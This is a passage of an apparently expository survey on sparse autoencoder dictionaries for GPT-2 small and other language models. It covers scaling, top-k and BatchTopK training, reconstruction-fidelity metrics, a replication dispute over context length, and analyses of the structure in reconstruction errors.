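Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed before the error stops falling grows roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small, where n is the number of latents. Going from 32,768 latents to 131,072 takes about 2.3 times as many tokens. Because there are four times as many latents, the average latent is active on about 57% as many tokens during training. Gao and colleagues note that the trend must break down at some width, or the number of training examples per latent would approach zero. Earlier layers also need noticeably more tokens than later ones.

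The reconstruction error falls roughly as n^−0.26, where n is the number of latents, so four times as many latents would cut it by about 30%, leaving aside any part that never shrinks. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors and found an exponent of only −0.04, or a cut of about 5% for the same increase. So GPT-2's activations have structure that a dictionary can exploit and that random vectors lack. The fits improved when they allowed for an error that no width removes, and they suspect that some of the activation is close to unstructured noise.

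We cannot infer from these curves how many features GPT-2 small has at layer 8. The error keeps falling as latents are added, but this is partly automatic, because choosing 32 directions from a longer list allows more possible combinations. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1, which could have a latent for every possible activation vector and reconstruct all of them perfectly while revealing nothing about their structure. Good reconstruction from few latents is therefore not enough evidence that a dictionary contains the right features.

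Raising k also improves reconstruction, but from about k = 256, and especially at 512, some GPT-2 small dictionaries have many dense latents and the scaling trends bend. With 512 directions for a 768-dimensional vector, the SAE can get a low error by learning the directions with the most variance and using them nearly all the time.

The paper's best-known figures are for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and 7% of the latents were dead. They fitted their formula for predicting error from both n and k only to GPT-4 SAEs, so its constants should not be applied to GPT-2 small.

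### From a fixed k to a variable one

Gao and colleagues list the fixed k as a limitation of their method. Every token gets the same number of latents, which they consider probably suboptimal, and they would have preferred to fix only the average. A token in the middle of a complicated sentence may need more than 32 latents, and the first token of a text may need far fewer.

Users cannot easily fix this by changing k after training. In an experiment that appears only in the June 2024 version, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with one value of k and ran them with another. Reconstruction improved when k was slightly above the training value but became much worse beyond that. Replacing top-k with a fixed threshold caused the same problem whenever it let through more latents than in training. Gao and colleagues call this a kind of overfitting to k. Adding a second reconstruction loss at 4k, with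 a weight of one eighth, made the SAE work across the whole range of k, though reconstruction at the original k was slightly less accurate.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training rule instead. For a batch of B tokens, BatchTopK keeps the B × k highest activations in the whole batch, however they are distributed among the tokens. Here is the toy dictionary on a batch of three tokens with k = 1:

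| Token | Scores | Top-k | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 2) | 3, 1, −2.6 | keeps 3, error 1 | keeps 3 and 1, error 0 |
| (−0.2, −0.6) | −1.2, −1.6, 2 | keeps 2, error 0 | keeps 2, error 0 |
| (1.2, 1.1) | 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 | keeps 0.2, error 0.01 | keeps nothing, error 0.05 |

Both rules use three latents in total, but the summed error is 1.01 for top-k and 0.05 for BatchTopK. The bias b_dec alone nearly reconstructs the third token, and that token's latent is more useful on the first token. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of constrained optimisation. Top-k in effect sets a separate penalty on an active latent for each token, whereas BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch.

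The rule creates a new problem because a token's latents depend on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore use a single threshold for all latents and tokens. They set it to the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. In the toy batch, that smallest activation is 1.

BatchTopK was tested at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents and a billion training tokens. At an average of 32 active latents, it mostly gave better reconstructions and smaller loss increases than top-k. It also beat JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, at every sparsity level tested on this model. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU but had the smaller loss increase only at k = 16.

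The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly beginning-of-text markers, whose activations carry little information. This is good evidence that fixing the number at 32 suits many tokens poorly. Bussmann and colleagues did not directly test whether BatchTopK's latents are easier to interpret.

BatchTopK is still used, for example in every SAE of *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Other designs set the number of active latents for each input independently of the batch. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is and sets k accordingly. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the number during training through a differentiable version of top-k, which takes more compute. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses sparsemax, a function that sets some of its outputs to exactly zero, with the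 number depending on the input. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which works with SAEs for vision models, keeps k fixed but brings back a sparsity penalty on the activations before the selection.

A hard cutoff also affects how to interpret an inactive latent. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 and checked whether the latents active on a text stayed active when the text was paraphrased. Rare latents, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active 64.5% of the time with k = 32 and 49.7% of the time with k = 128, even though reconstruction was better at k = 128. Changing the width between 3,072 and 12,288 latents made little difference.

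This seems to happen because many latents score close to the cutoff. In one example, the SAE kept 128 latents, and the one ranked 128th fell to 155th after the paraphrase and switched off, although the sentence meant the same thing. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%. Huang and colleagues averaged activations over each text for this test, whereas OpenAI's dictionaries work on single tokens, so the percentages may not carry over. But the same thing can happen in any top-k dictionary. A latent can be inactive on a token even though the model represents what it detects, because 32 other latents scored higher.

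Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training loss that keeps the original text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used to choose the settings, this raised the share of rare latents that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

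## How faithfully the dictionaries reconstruct the model

Bloom's dictionaries capture 91% to 99% of the variation at each layer, but GPT-2 small predicts text less well when it runs on their reconstructions. The loss increases most at layer 11, from 3.3 to 3.57. This raises the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, from about 27 to 35.5, or 31%. A model with a perplexity of 27 is as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 27 tokens. At layer 8, perplexity rises by about 16%. Bloom gave the normal loss only to one decimal, so the true rise in perplexity at layer 11 could be from 25% to 38%.

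A commenter on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* thought that 0.3 was a lot to lose. It is roughly the gap between the 410-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models in the open Pythia family. Another commenter guessed that this was roughly right, but pointed out that the Pythia figures come from different text and a different tokenizer, and that there is no GPT-2 model smaller than GPT-2 small to compare with. Bloom accepted the criticism and proposed calling the reconstruction scores pretty good only compared with earlier attempts.

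### Why variance explained can mislead

Variance explained depends only on the size of an error, whereas the effect on the model's predictions also depends on its direction. Suppose one direction of the stream accounts for 99% of the variation and another for 1%, and the prediction depends only on the second. An SAE that reproduces the first direction exactly and always outputs the average for the second would explain 99% of the variance and ruin the prediction. For small errors,

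loss increase ≈ g · (x̂ − x)

where g is the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as the stream moves in each direction.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compares SAEs in two Pythia models. With eight active latents, an SAE in the middle of the 410-million-parameter model explained 96% of the variance, against 81% for one in the 70-million-parameter model. But the loss rose by 76% in the larger model and 66% in the smaller. The squared error per token was almost four times as large in the larger model, but it was a smaller share of the variance because the activations' variance was 18 times as large.

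This is weak evidence about model size, because the confidence intervals overlap and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. In a comparison with 32 active latents, the larger model came out ahead after ten times as much training. A further run on the smaller model is more informative about the metric itself. Five times as much training halved the loss increase, from 66% to 33%, but raised variance explained only from 81% to 86%.

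In the last layers of GPT-2 small, better reconstruction does not mean less damage to predictions. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of OpenAI's dictionaries grows with depth and then falls in the last two layers, but the damage to predictions keeps growing to the end. Similarly, in Bloom's suite, the variance explained and the loss increase are both higher at layer 11 than at layer 9. Gao and colleagues plot their results by layer without listing the values, so readers can compare the trends in the two suites but not the exact figures.

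The first token of a text is another example. At layers where its vector is unusually long, SAEs reconstruct it with very low normalised error, yet the reconstruction worsens the prediction there more than at other positions. Gao and colleagues suspect that the long component is mainly used by attention at later tokens. If so, an SAE can achieve a very low error at the first token by reproducing a component that matters little for the prediction there.

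Variance explained is more useful within one layer. For SAEs at layer 8 with the same L0, Gao and colleagues found that both the loss increase and the KL divergence follow a power law in the reconstruction error as the width changes. So variance explained can rank dictionaries that differ only in width, but it is unreliable for comparing dictionaries across layers or training methods.

An obvious alternative is to train on the predictions themselves. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, kept GPT-2 small fixed and trained SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output with the reconstruction inserted. They kept the L1 penalty. At equal L0, these end-to-end SAEs had less than 45% of the loss increase of ordinary ones. A wider dictionary or twice as much training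 data did not noticeably help the ordinary SAEs to catch up. Here are three of their SAEs from before block 6, chosen to have similar loss increases:

| What the SAE learns to match | L0 | Living latents | Loss increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

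The SAE trained only on the output reconstructs the activations much worse at layer 6 and every later layer. The model might therefore be reaching a similar output through a different computation, so a small loss increase is not enough to show that it is still working in its usual way. Braun and colleagues designed the SAE in the last row to prevent this. Its errors in the later layers are close to those of the ordinary SAE, but it takes 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

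The output can also change in ways that the average loss increase doesn't measure. Suppose GPT-2 gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and inserting the SAE changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

A worse dictionary can produce a reconstruction that is better by every measure. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared five designs on GPT-2 small at an L0 of about 32. Four explained 87% to 90% of the variance. The fifth explained 98% using matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. But 517 of its latents were duplicates, compared with 161 or fewer in each of the others, and only 83% of its dictionary was usable.

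### Loss recovered

Many papers turn the loss increase into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_normal)

L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activations. An SAE that does no better than zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

The trouble is that zeroing the residual stream does far more damage than zeroing one component. Without the output of one attention layer, the model still has everything else in the stream. Without the stream itself, it loses all it has computed about the text so far. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists results for Pythia-2.8B that show how much this matters:

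| Where the SAE is | Normal loss | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention output, layer 4 | 1.970 | 1.982 | 2.036 | 81% |
| Residual stream, layer 12 | 1.970 | 2.502 | 10.656 | 94% |

The residual-stream SAE raises the loss about 43 times as much but gets the higher score. Its score of 94% corresponds to a perplexity 70% above normal. Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, warns that the score "inflates the apparent quality" on the residual stream for this reason.

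A single component can have the same problem if the model depends on it heavily enough. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), zeroing the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP raised the loss from 3.12 to 132.27. Guessing uniformly among all 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so an SAE that reduced GPT-2 to uniform guessing would still recover 94% of the loss.

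Replacing the activations with their mean is a somewhat stricter baseline than replacing them with zeros. Leask and colleagues report both versions for their SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With 24,576 latents, loss recovered is 97.5% against zeros and 96.3% against the mean. An SAE with 768 latents, one for each dimension of the stream, gets 91.5% against zeros, and one with 98,304 gets 98.0%. The larger of these two has 128 times as many latents and shrinks the unrecovered part from 8.5% to 2.0%, so the loss increase falls by about three quarters.

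Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the one running on reconstructions. Their SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros. By the compute measure, GPT-4 with this SAE inserted is only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This measure requires a series of similar models trained with less compute. OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, but someone would have to train one for GPT-2 small.

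### The failed replication

Sam Marks, a reader who had published SAEs for Pythia, could not reproduce Bloom's loss figures. Marks ran separate evaluation code on Bloom's layers 1 and 7 and got a much higher loss, though L0 and the L1 term agreed with Bloom's. Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be in either person's code, and wondered whether Bloom had counted padding, the easily predicted filler added to short texts.

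Bloom re-ran the evaluation on more data and again got low losses. GPT-2's generated text also seemed about as good as usual with an SAE inserted. Bloom estimated an 80% chance of a simple bug and suggested that Marks had used the wrong activations, a lot of padding or a different dataset. Marks then confirmed that two software libraries gave the same activations, and switched to OpenWebText. The squared error improved, but the loss at layer 1 was still very bad.

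Bloom then tested Marks's SAEs and got poor results there too. Bloom briefly thought this might be because the two codebases treated the decoder bias differently, but withdrew the idea after correcting for this helped with only some of the SAEs.

Logan Riggs, who had loaded Bloom's SAEs and got losses close to the published ones, found the real reason Marks's results differed from Bloom's. Bloom had evaluated passages of 128 tokens, the same length as in training, and Marks had used longer ones. The SAEs did well within 128 tokens but markedly worse beyond that. When Marks limited the evaluation to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

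Bloom's figures were right for the length of text the SAEs had trained on. But GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens, and Marks warned that anyone who used the SAEs on ordinary text without accounting for length would soon see things "go off the rails". Marks suggested reporting the loss increase both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths.

### Longer texts and benchmarks

At the end of February 2024, Evan Anders and Bloom measured the effect in more detail. They ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in passages of 1,024 tokens and replaced the residual stream with its reconstruction at one layer at a time. The squared error, L0 and loss increase were all reasonable up to position 128. Beyond that, all three rose sharply, most at about layers 1 to 4. The dictionaries for the last layers worked well until around position 200, but the one for layer 0 worked well only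 up to the training length. Longer activation vectors can't be the reason, because the vectors were slightly shorter at late positions than at early ones.

GPT-2's position embeddings are the most likely reason Bloom's SAEs break down past 128 tokens. Those SAEs were trained with only the first 128 of the 1,024 position vectors. Marks's SAEs for a small Pythia model were also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, but they did not break down on longer ones. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers and add no position vector to the residual stream. But Marks also trained on sequences of varying length, with padding on the left, which could explain the difference instead.

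Participants discussing Anders and Bloom's results questioned whether position embeddings explain the failure at every layer. They probably account for most of it at layer 0, where the residual stream contains only embeddings. Activations at later layers are about ten times as large, so the original position vector is only a small part of what those SAEs receive. One participant thought the encoder was instead failing to separate real features from noise because its input was unfamiliar. However, GPT-2's blocks may use the position vector to add more position information to the stream, so the vector's small size doesn't rule out position as the cause. One participant proposed testing this directly by adding the correct position vector back to the reconstruction and measuring how much of the loss increase disappeared.

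The simplest way to avoid the problem is to train on long passages, as Braun and colleagues did with 1,024-token passages. OpenAI trained its dictionaries on passages of only 64 tokens, so users should check them on longer texts too.

Anders and Bloom also gave the model 1,000 questions from Lambada, a benchmark in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 small normally gets 26.6% right. Replacing an early layer changed this little, but replacing a late one lowered it appreciably. Replacing layer 10 or layer 11 gave about the same loss, but accuracy was lower with layer 11. The loss increase also had a similar distribution whether the SAE had turned a right answer into a wrong one or left it right, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on this task. The effects of the errors looked close to random. For the same question, the probability of the right word rose when some layers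 were replaced and fell when others were.

The early-layer dictionaries are the most faithful on short texts but the least faithful on long ones. In the Children's Book Test, the model fills in a missing noun after reading 20 sentences of context, which is much longer than the SAEs' training passages. Its normal accuracy on 1,000 questions was 41.9%. Accuracy dropped to about zero when an SAE replaced an early layer and to about two thirds of normal when one replaced a late layer.

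### Replacing several layers at once

Bloom had tried only one SAE at a time, so the loss figures don't show the effect of using all twelve, which a layer-by-layer inventory needs. The commenter who had objected to the 0.3 increase asked whether the errors would add up, possibly faster than linearly. Adding Bloom's twelve loss increases gives 1.67, which would multiply perplexity by about five. The real figure could be lower if all the SAEs miss roughly the same information, since a later SAE cannot lose what an earlier one has already removed. It could be higher if errors at one layer make the next SAE's input harder to reconstruct.

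Anders and Bloom replaced one layer's activations with their SAE reconstruction, let the model continue, and passed the altered activations to the SAE at a later layer. They used only the first 100 positions, to avoid the context-length problem. Most replacements raised the later SAE's L0, and replacing an early layer tended to raise its squared error as well. The layer 9 SAE did badly whichever earlier layer they replaced, and the layer 3 SAE did especially badly when they replaced layer 2. They cautiously suggested that layer 9 might do something essential with information that all the earlier SAEs miss.

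*sae regularization produces more interpretable models* uses "compound cross-entropy loss increase" to mean the total increase in loss when SAE reconstructions replace the stream at every layer. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes small changes to a language model's weights so that its output with an SAE inserted is closer to the original. This lowers the loss, but the dictionary then describes a slightly different model.

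Every layer can be replaced with fairly limited damage. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) put transcoders at every layer of GPT-2 Large. These resemble SAEs but predict the next layer's state instead of reconstructing the current one. Together they raised perplexity by 11.8% and lowered the Lambada score by 4.3 points. After the transcoders were trained further to predict the next layer's sparse code, the increase was 6.8% and the drop 2.2 points. A control with the same additional training but the original target reached 8.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement in perplexity came from the additional training rather than the new target. These increases are smaller than the one from Bloom's layer 11 SAE alone, but the model is larger and the method different, so we cannot infer from them how Bloom's twelve SAEs would perform together.

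### Do narrow tasks need full fidelity?

Another commenter on Bloom's post asked whether this matters for the usual purposes of SAEs. A large loss increase would be a serious problem if the goal is to replace the whole model with an interpretable version of equal quality. Explaining one narrow task, or monitoring a model for lies, may not require such a replacement.

The commenter who had raised the 0.3 increase replied that good results on a narrow task are too easy to get. In the extreme case of a single token, the stream has just one vector per layer, so one could call each vector a feature, link them with simple linear maps and reproduce the model perfectly. The explanation would be nonsense and would fail on the next prompt. SAEs train on far more than one token, but a milder form of the problem could remain. A network has a limited number of parameters, so it presumably uses general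 algorithms for many tasks. If its explanation needs a different set of features for each task, and these don't combine into a good reconstruction overall, the features are probably not the variables the model computes with. The commenter was particularly worried about using these features to predict behaviour such as deception.

The other side doubted both steps. One commenter argued that large models may get their abilities from a huge number of crude heuristics, in which case there may be no small set of general algorithms to find, but admitted that it was hard to prove either view right. The other side also argued that explanations of narrow tasks can generalise. In indirect object identification, for example, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers used their explanation of how it does this to find adversarial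 examples, which they could not have done with an explanation of a single token.

Two small experiments from the same discussion suggest that whether a reconstruction is faithful enough depends on the task. In one, a commenter rebuilt the stream from only its most active latents and watched an attention head that normally attends to "Mary" and not "John". Three latents were enough to preserve this pattern, but more were needed when "Martha" replaced "John". A lossy reconstruction can therefore be good enough to explain a coarse distinction but not a finer one. In the other experiment, a commenter working with Nanda found that an SAE with an L0 of 50, cut down to its ten most active latents, did better on their task than an SAE with an L0 of 10. So some latents that improve the overall reconstruction may be unnecessary for a particular task.

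Researchers have continued to use Bloom's dictionaries for narrow tasks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which calls them the de facto reference release for GPT-2 small, applies them to indirect object identification. Newer benchmarks also test what one can do with the latents. In one test from Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, an SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a learned mask selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The score is high if the edit changes one attribute, such as the country, and leaves others, such as the language, unchanged. SAEs trained on randomly initialised models serve as a baseline and generally score much lower.

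## What the reconstruction errors leave out

Every reconstruction misses part of the residual stream vector. If the missing part were only noise, a dictionary could still list everything the model uses. The loss increases in Bloom's and OpenAI's suites don't show whether it is noise, because almost any change to the vector raises the loss somewhat. A better test is to compare the SAE's errors with artificial errors of the same size.

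### Errors worse than random ones

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee made this comparison for Bloom's dictionaries, using 2 million tokens of text in passages of 128. For each token, Gurnee measured the distance ε between the true vector x and its reconstruction x̂, then drew a random vector at the same distance:

x′ = x + εu, where u is a random direction of length 1

The squared error is the same for x̂ and x′, but substituting x̂ into the model gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as substituting x′, depending on the layer. The gap in loss was similar. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upwards, so a few bad tokens do not explain the higher divergence.

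One possible cause of the damage was shrinkage, since the L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short. But when Gurnee kept the direction of x and changed its length to that of x̂, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching x̂ to the length of x did not help, so the damage comes from the direction of the error.

Another possibility was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens point the same way and add up, whereas random errors are independent. To test this, Gurnee replaced the vector at only one token, the 32nd in each passage. The KL divergence was lower overall, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much as the random vector, both at that token and, except at layer 11, at the next one.

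The gap varied a lot between tokens. At layer 6, many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random vector, and many others were far worse. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have large gaps at other layers. Rare tokens were no worse than common ones. For SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee did not know the cause, but suggested several:

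- Real activations may occupy only part of the 768-dimensional space, so that a random error is partly wasted on directions the model ignores.
- The L1 penalty may drop features that are active very often or in groups. GPT-2's position embeddings span about 20 dimensions, so recording a token's exact position could take 20 latents. A mention of Central Park might also activate features for New York City, New York State and the United States.
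- Some features may not be single directions, such as features arranged in a circle.
- The SAEs may need more training, or a different width and sparsity at each layer.
- GPT-2 may be unusual. The SAEs for its attention layers came from another group, but Gurnee tested no other model.

### A fairer baseline

The first explanation turned out to matter most. In Gurnee's hypothetical example, activations use only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores the rest. On average, half of a random error's squared length falls in the ignored dimensions. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the squared length, so an error of the same length confined to the used dimensions would raise it about twice as much. A ratio of 2 would then show only that SAE errors lie where activations normally vary.

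Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a baseline that takes this into account:

1. Measure the mean and covariance of real activations. The covariance records how much the activations vary in each direction.
2. Draw two random vectors, a and b, from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Subtract b from a, and rescale the difference to the length of the SAE's error.
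4. Add the result to x.

The perturbed activation is x′ = x + ε(a − b)/‖a − b‖. The error is now larger in directions where activations vary more. In a second version, a and b are real activations from other texts. If activations are sums of feature directions plus a constant, the constant cancels and a − b is a weighted sum of the model's own feature directions.

Subtracting two unrelated vectors also corrects a flaw in an earlier baseline, in which Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel moved x towards a random vector a, along the direction a − x. This removes part of x as well as adding part of a. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing −x change the output more than directions without it, so comparing SAE errors with the earlier baseline is unfair.

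Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap when they used noise spread equally over all directions. With either new baseline, the KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstruction. At layer 6 the two were nearly the same, for SAEs with several values of L0. The match varied considerably at other layers, and they don't know why. Daniel Lee's forum version of the paper suggests that the cause could be the baseline, the SAEs or something peculiar to certain layers.

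Gurnee's measurement is therefore still valid, but "pathological" is mostly the wrong description of the errors. They do much more damage than directionless noise, and at layer 6 about as much as realistic noise. Even an SAE error that matches this new baseline is harmful, because it does about as much damage as getting a random mixture of the model's features wrong by the same amount. Ideally, a dictionary would do better by leaving out what the model uses least. Because the new comparison uses averages, it does not explain why some reconstructions are much worse than others, or why the same tokens cause problems at several layers.

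### One direction can hide the rest

The share of variance left unexplained can also greatly understate how much an SAE leaves out. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained top-k SAEs with 3,072 latents and k = 64 on the residual stream after block 6 of GPT-2 small. The SAEs left only 0.44% of the variance unexplained, but about 97% of the variance lay along a single direction, almost entirely because of the very long vector at the first token. When the first position was excluded, the main direction accounted for only about 4% of the variance.

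The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error was in the other 3% of the variance. If w is the dominant direction's share, then

unexplained share outside it ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

With w = 0.9685, this gives 0.44% / 0.0315, or 14%. The SAEs still captured a lot of structure, since using the best 64 principal components for each token instead of 64 latents left 36% unexplained outside the dominant direction.

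On tokens with unusually long vectors, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan freed these latents for other uses by removing that direction before applying the SAE and adding it back afterwards. Although the dominant direction hides most of the error, handling it separately only reduced the loss increase from 0.081 to 0.074.

OpenAI's dictionaries largely avoid this problem because they rescale every vector to the same length. Delisle and Tan found that, after block 8, the dictionary with 32,768 latents left 17.7% of the variance unexplained and the one with 131,072 left 14.6%. Outside the main direction, the figures were only slightly higher, at 18.2% and 15.1%.

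They did not test Bloom's dictionaries, whose inputs keep their original lengths, but Bloom's published figures probably do not hide errors in this way. The layer 8 dictionary leaves 7.4% of the variance unexplained. If this were a share of the variance pooled across all tokens, and one direction held about 97% of that variance, the error would be more than twice the variance outside that direction. Bloom's code more likely computed the share for each token and then averaged, so the first token counted no more than any other.

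### Errors that a linear map can predict

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the error itself. They were following up the finding by Gao and colleagues that the error seems to level off above zero as SAEs get wider. They fitted a matrix B to predict an SAE's error from the original activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

A prediction of the error, fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others, captured 15% to 72% of the error's variation, depending on the SAE. A simpler linear formula captured 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. So the error is far from random, and the SAEs seem to be missing much of what lies in some large subspaces.

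Engels and colleagues tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, not GPT-2 small. Repeating the test on Bloom's dictionaries would take only a linear regression from the 768-dimensional activation x to the 768-dimensional error. The result might differ because the L1 penalty shrinks every active latent. This creates an error that points partly along x, and a linear map can easily predict that part. Engels and colleagues found that shrinkage was not the main reason their SAEs' errors were predictable, but those SAEs have less shrinkage.

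They then compared the linear part of the error with the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In one test they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear part left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left about 59%. The latents from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated measure of interpretability. This suggests that the linear part contains more features that the original SAE had not learned.

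Adding latents may not remove the remaining error. In the middle layers, widening SAEs at similar L0 shrank only the linear part of the error, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. Choosing the active latents with a slower search cut the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues also found that wide and narrow SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly, much as Gurnee found some tokens hard to reconstruct at several layers. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

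Some of the linear error seems to come from features that a general-purpose SAE has no room for. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text from Gemma 2 9B left a smaller error than general ones, and that more of it was nonlinear. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the cause of the part of the error that never shrinks is still an open question. The survey also cautions against comparing published figures for "dark matter", because the term covers several measurements.

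### Training on the model's output

The end-to-end SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained for GPT-2 small avoid the problem of deciding which errors matter, because their loss penalises changes to the model's predictions. With downstream reconstruction, the full loss is

KL divergence of the output + φ‖z‖₁ + β × average squared error in the stream at later layers

where φ and β are constants. The plain end-to-end version leaves out the last term. Each SAE had 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages. Braun and colleagues placed these SAEs, and ordinary "local" ones for comparison, before blocks 2, 6 and 10. Here are the loss increases for SAEs with roughly similar L0, which is given in brackets:

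| Layer | Local | End-to-end | With downstream reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

The end-to-end SAEs preserve the predictions better than local SAEs but leave out far more of the activation. At equal loss increase, the plain end-to-end reconstructions at layer 10 were on average 15% as long as the originals, excluding the first token, while local reconstructions were 91% as long. GPT-2 still works with such short reconstructions partly because each layer rescales its input before using it. The direction of the end-to-end reconstructions was also less accurate. Much of what a local SAE reconstructs is therefore not needed for the predictions.

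Braun and colleagues traced one such case at layer 10, where the direction with the most variance is almost exactly that of the first token's long vector. The SAE with downstream reconstruction reproduced this component accurately at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). When they replaced the component at all later positions with values from other texts, the predictions hardly changed. The KL divergence was 0.01, the smallest for any of the top 30 directions. Errors in this component at later positions therefore barely affect the predictions, yet the local SAE had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from this direction, compared with two in the same cluster for the SAE with downstream reconstruction.

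Lee and Heimersheim measured how much the output changed when they pushed the stream along latents that were inactive in the passage. If end-to-end latents are closer to the model's own features, pushing along them should have a large effect. At layer 6, with SAEs whose L0 was about 30, plain end-to-end latents had the least effect of any kind, though still more than a random direction. Local latents also had more effect than those trained with downstream reconstruction, but this difference shrank for larger pushes.

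Their explanation is that plain end-to-end latents point more evenly in all directions, including ones that real activations rarely take. In the forum version, Daniel Lee suggests that these SAEs lower the KL divergence by exploiting those rarely used directions, which would be nearly the opposite of finding the model's features. It is less clear whether downstream reconstruction prevents this. Another weakness of the comparison is that SAEs with equal L0 do not preserve the model's predictions equally well.

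### What a list of latents does not specify

Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error would not specify which latents can occur together, or how strongly. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters by assembling artificial activations from Bloom's layer 1 latents.

The test relies on a finding by Heimersheim and Mendel that real activations sit on plateaus, where small random changes have little effect on GPT-2's output. The same changes have more effect when made to a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel suggested that the model corrects small errors, which it might need to do if features in superposition interfere with one another. A commenter replied that plateaus could arise without superposition. Whatever their cause, researchers can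 use plateaus to check whether an artificial activation behaves like a real one.

Giglemiani and colleagues started from a real activation and replaced its active latents with others, keeping the same activation strengths. They did this in three ways:

- Random: choose the new latents at random.
- Baseline: replace each latent with one that is active about equally often.
- Structured: choose a new strongest latent that is active about as often as the old one, then choose the others so that their angles to it match those in the original.

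In the first experiment, they moved real activations towards each kind of artificial one and recorded when the final layer's activations changed most sharply. This happened after 41 steps on average when the target was another real activation, compared with 43 for structured activations, 50 for baseline ones and 52 for random points that did not use latents. Structured activations therefore looked almost real, but this was partly because they were closer to the starting point than the baseline ones. When steps were measured as fractions of the distance to the target, activations made from randomly chosen latents matched real ones slightly better than structured activations did.

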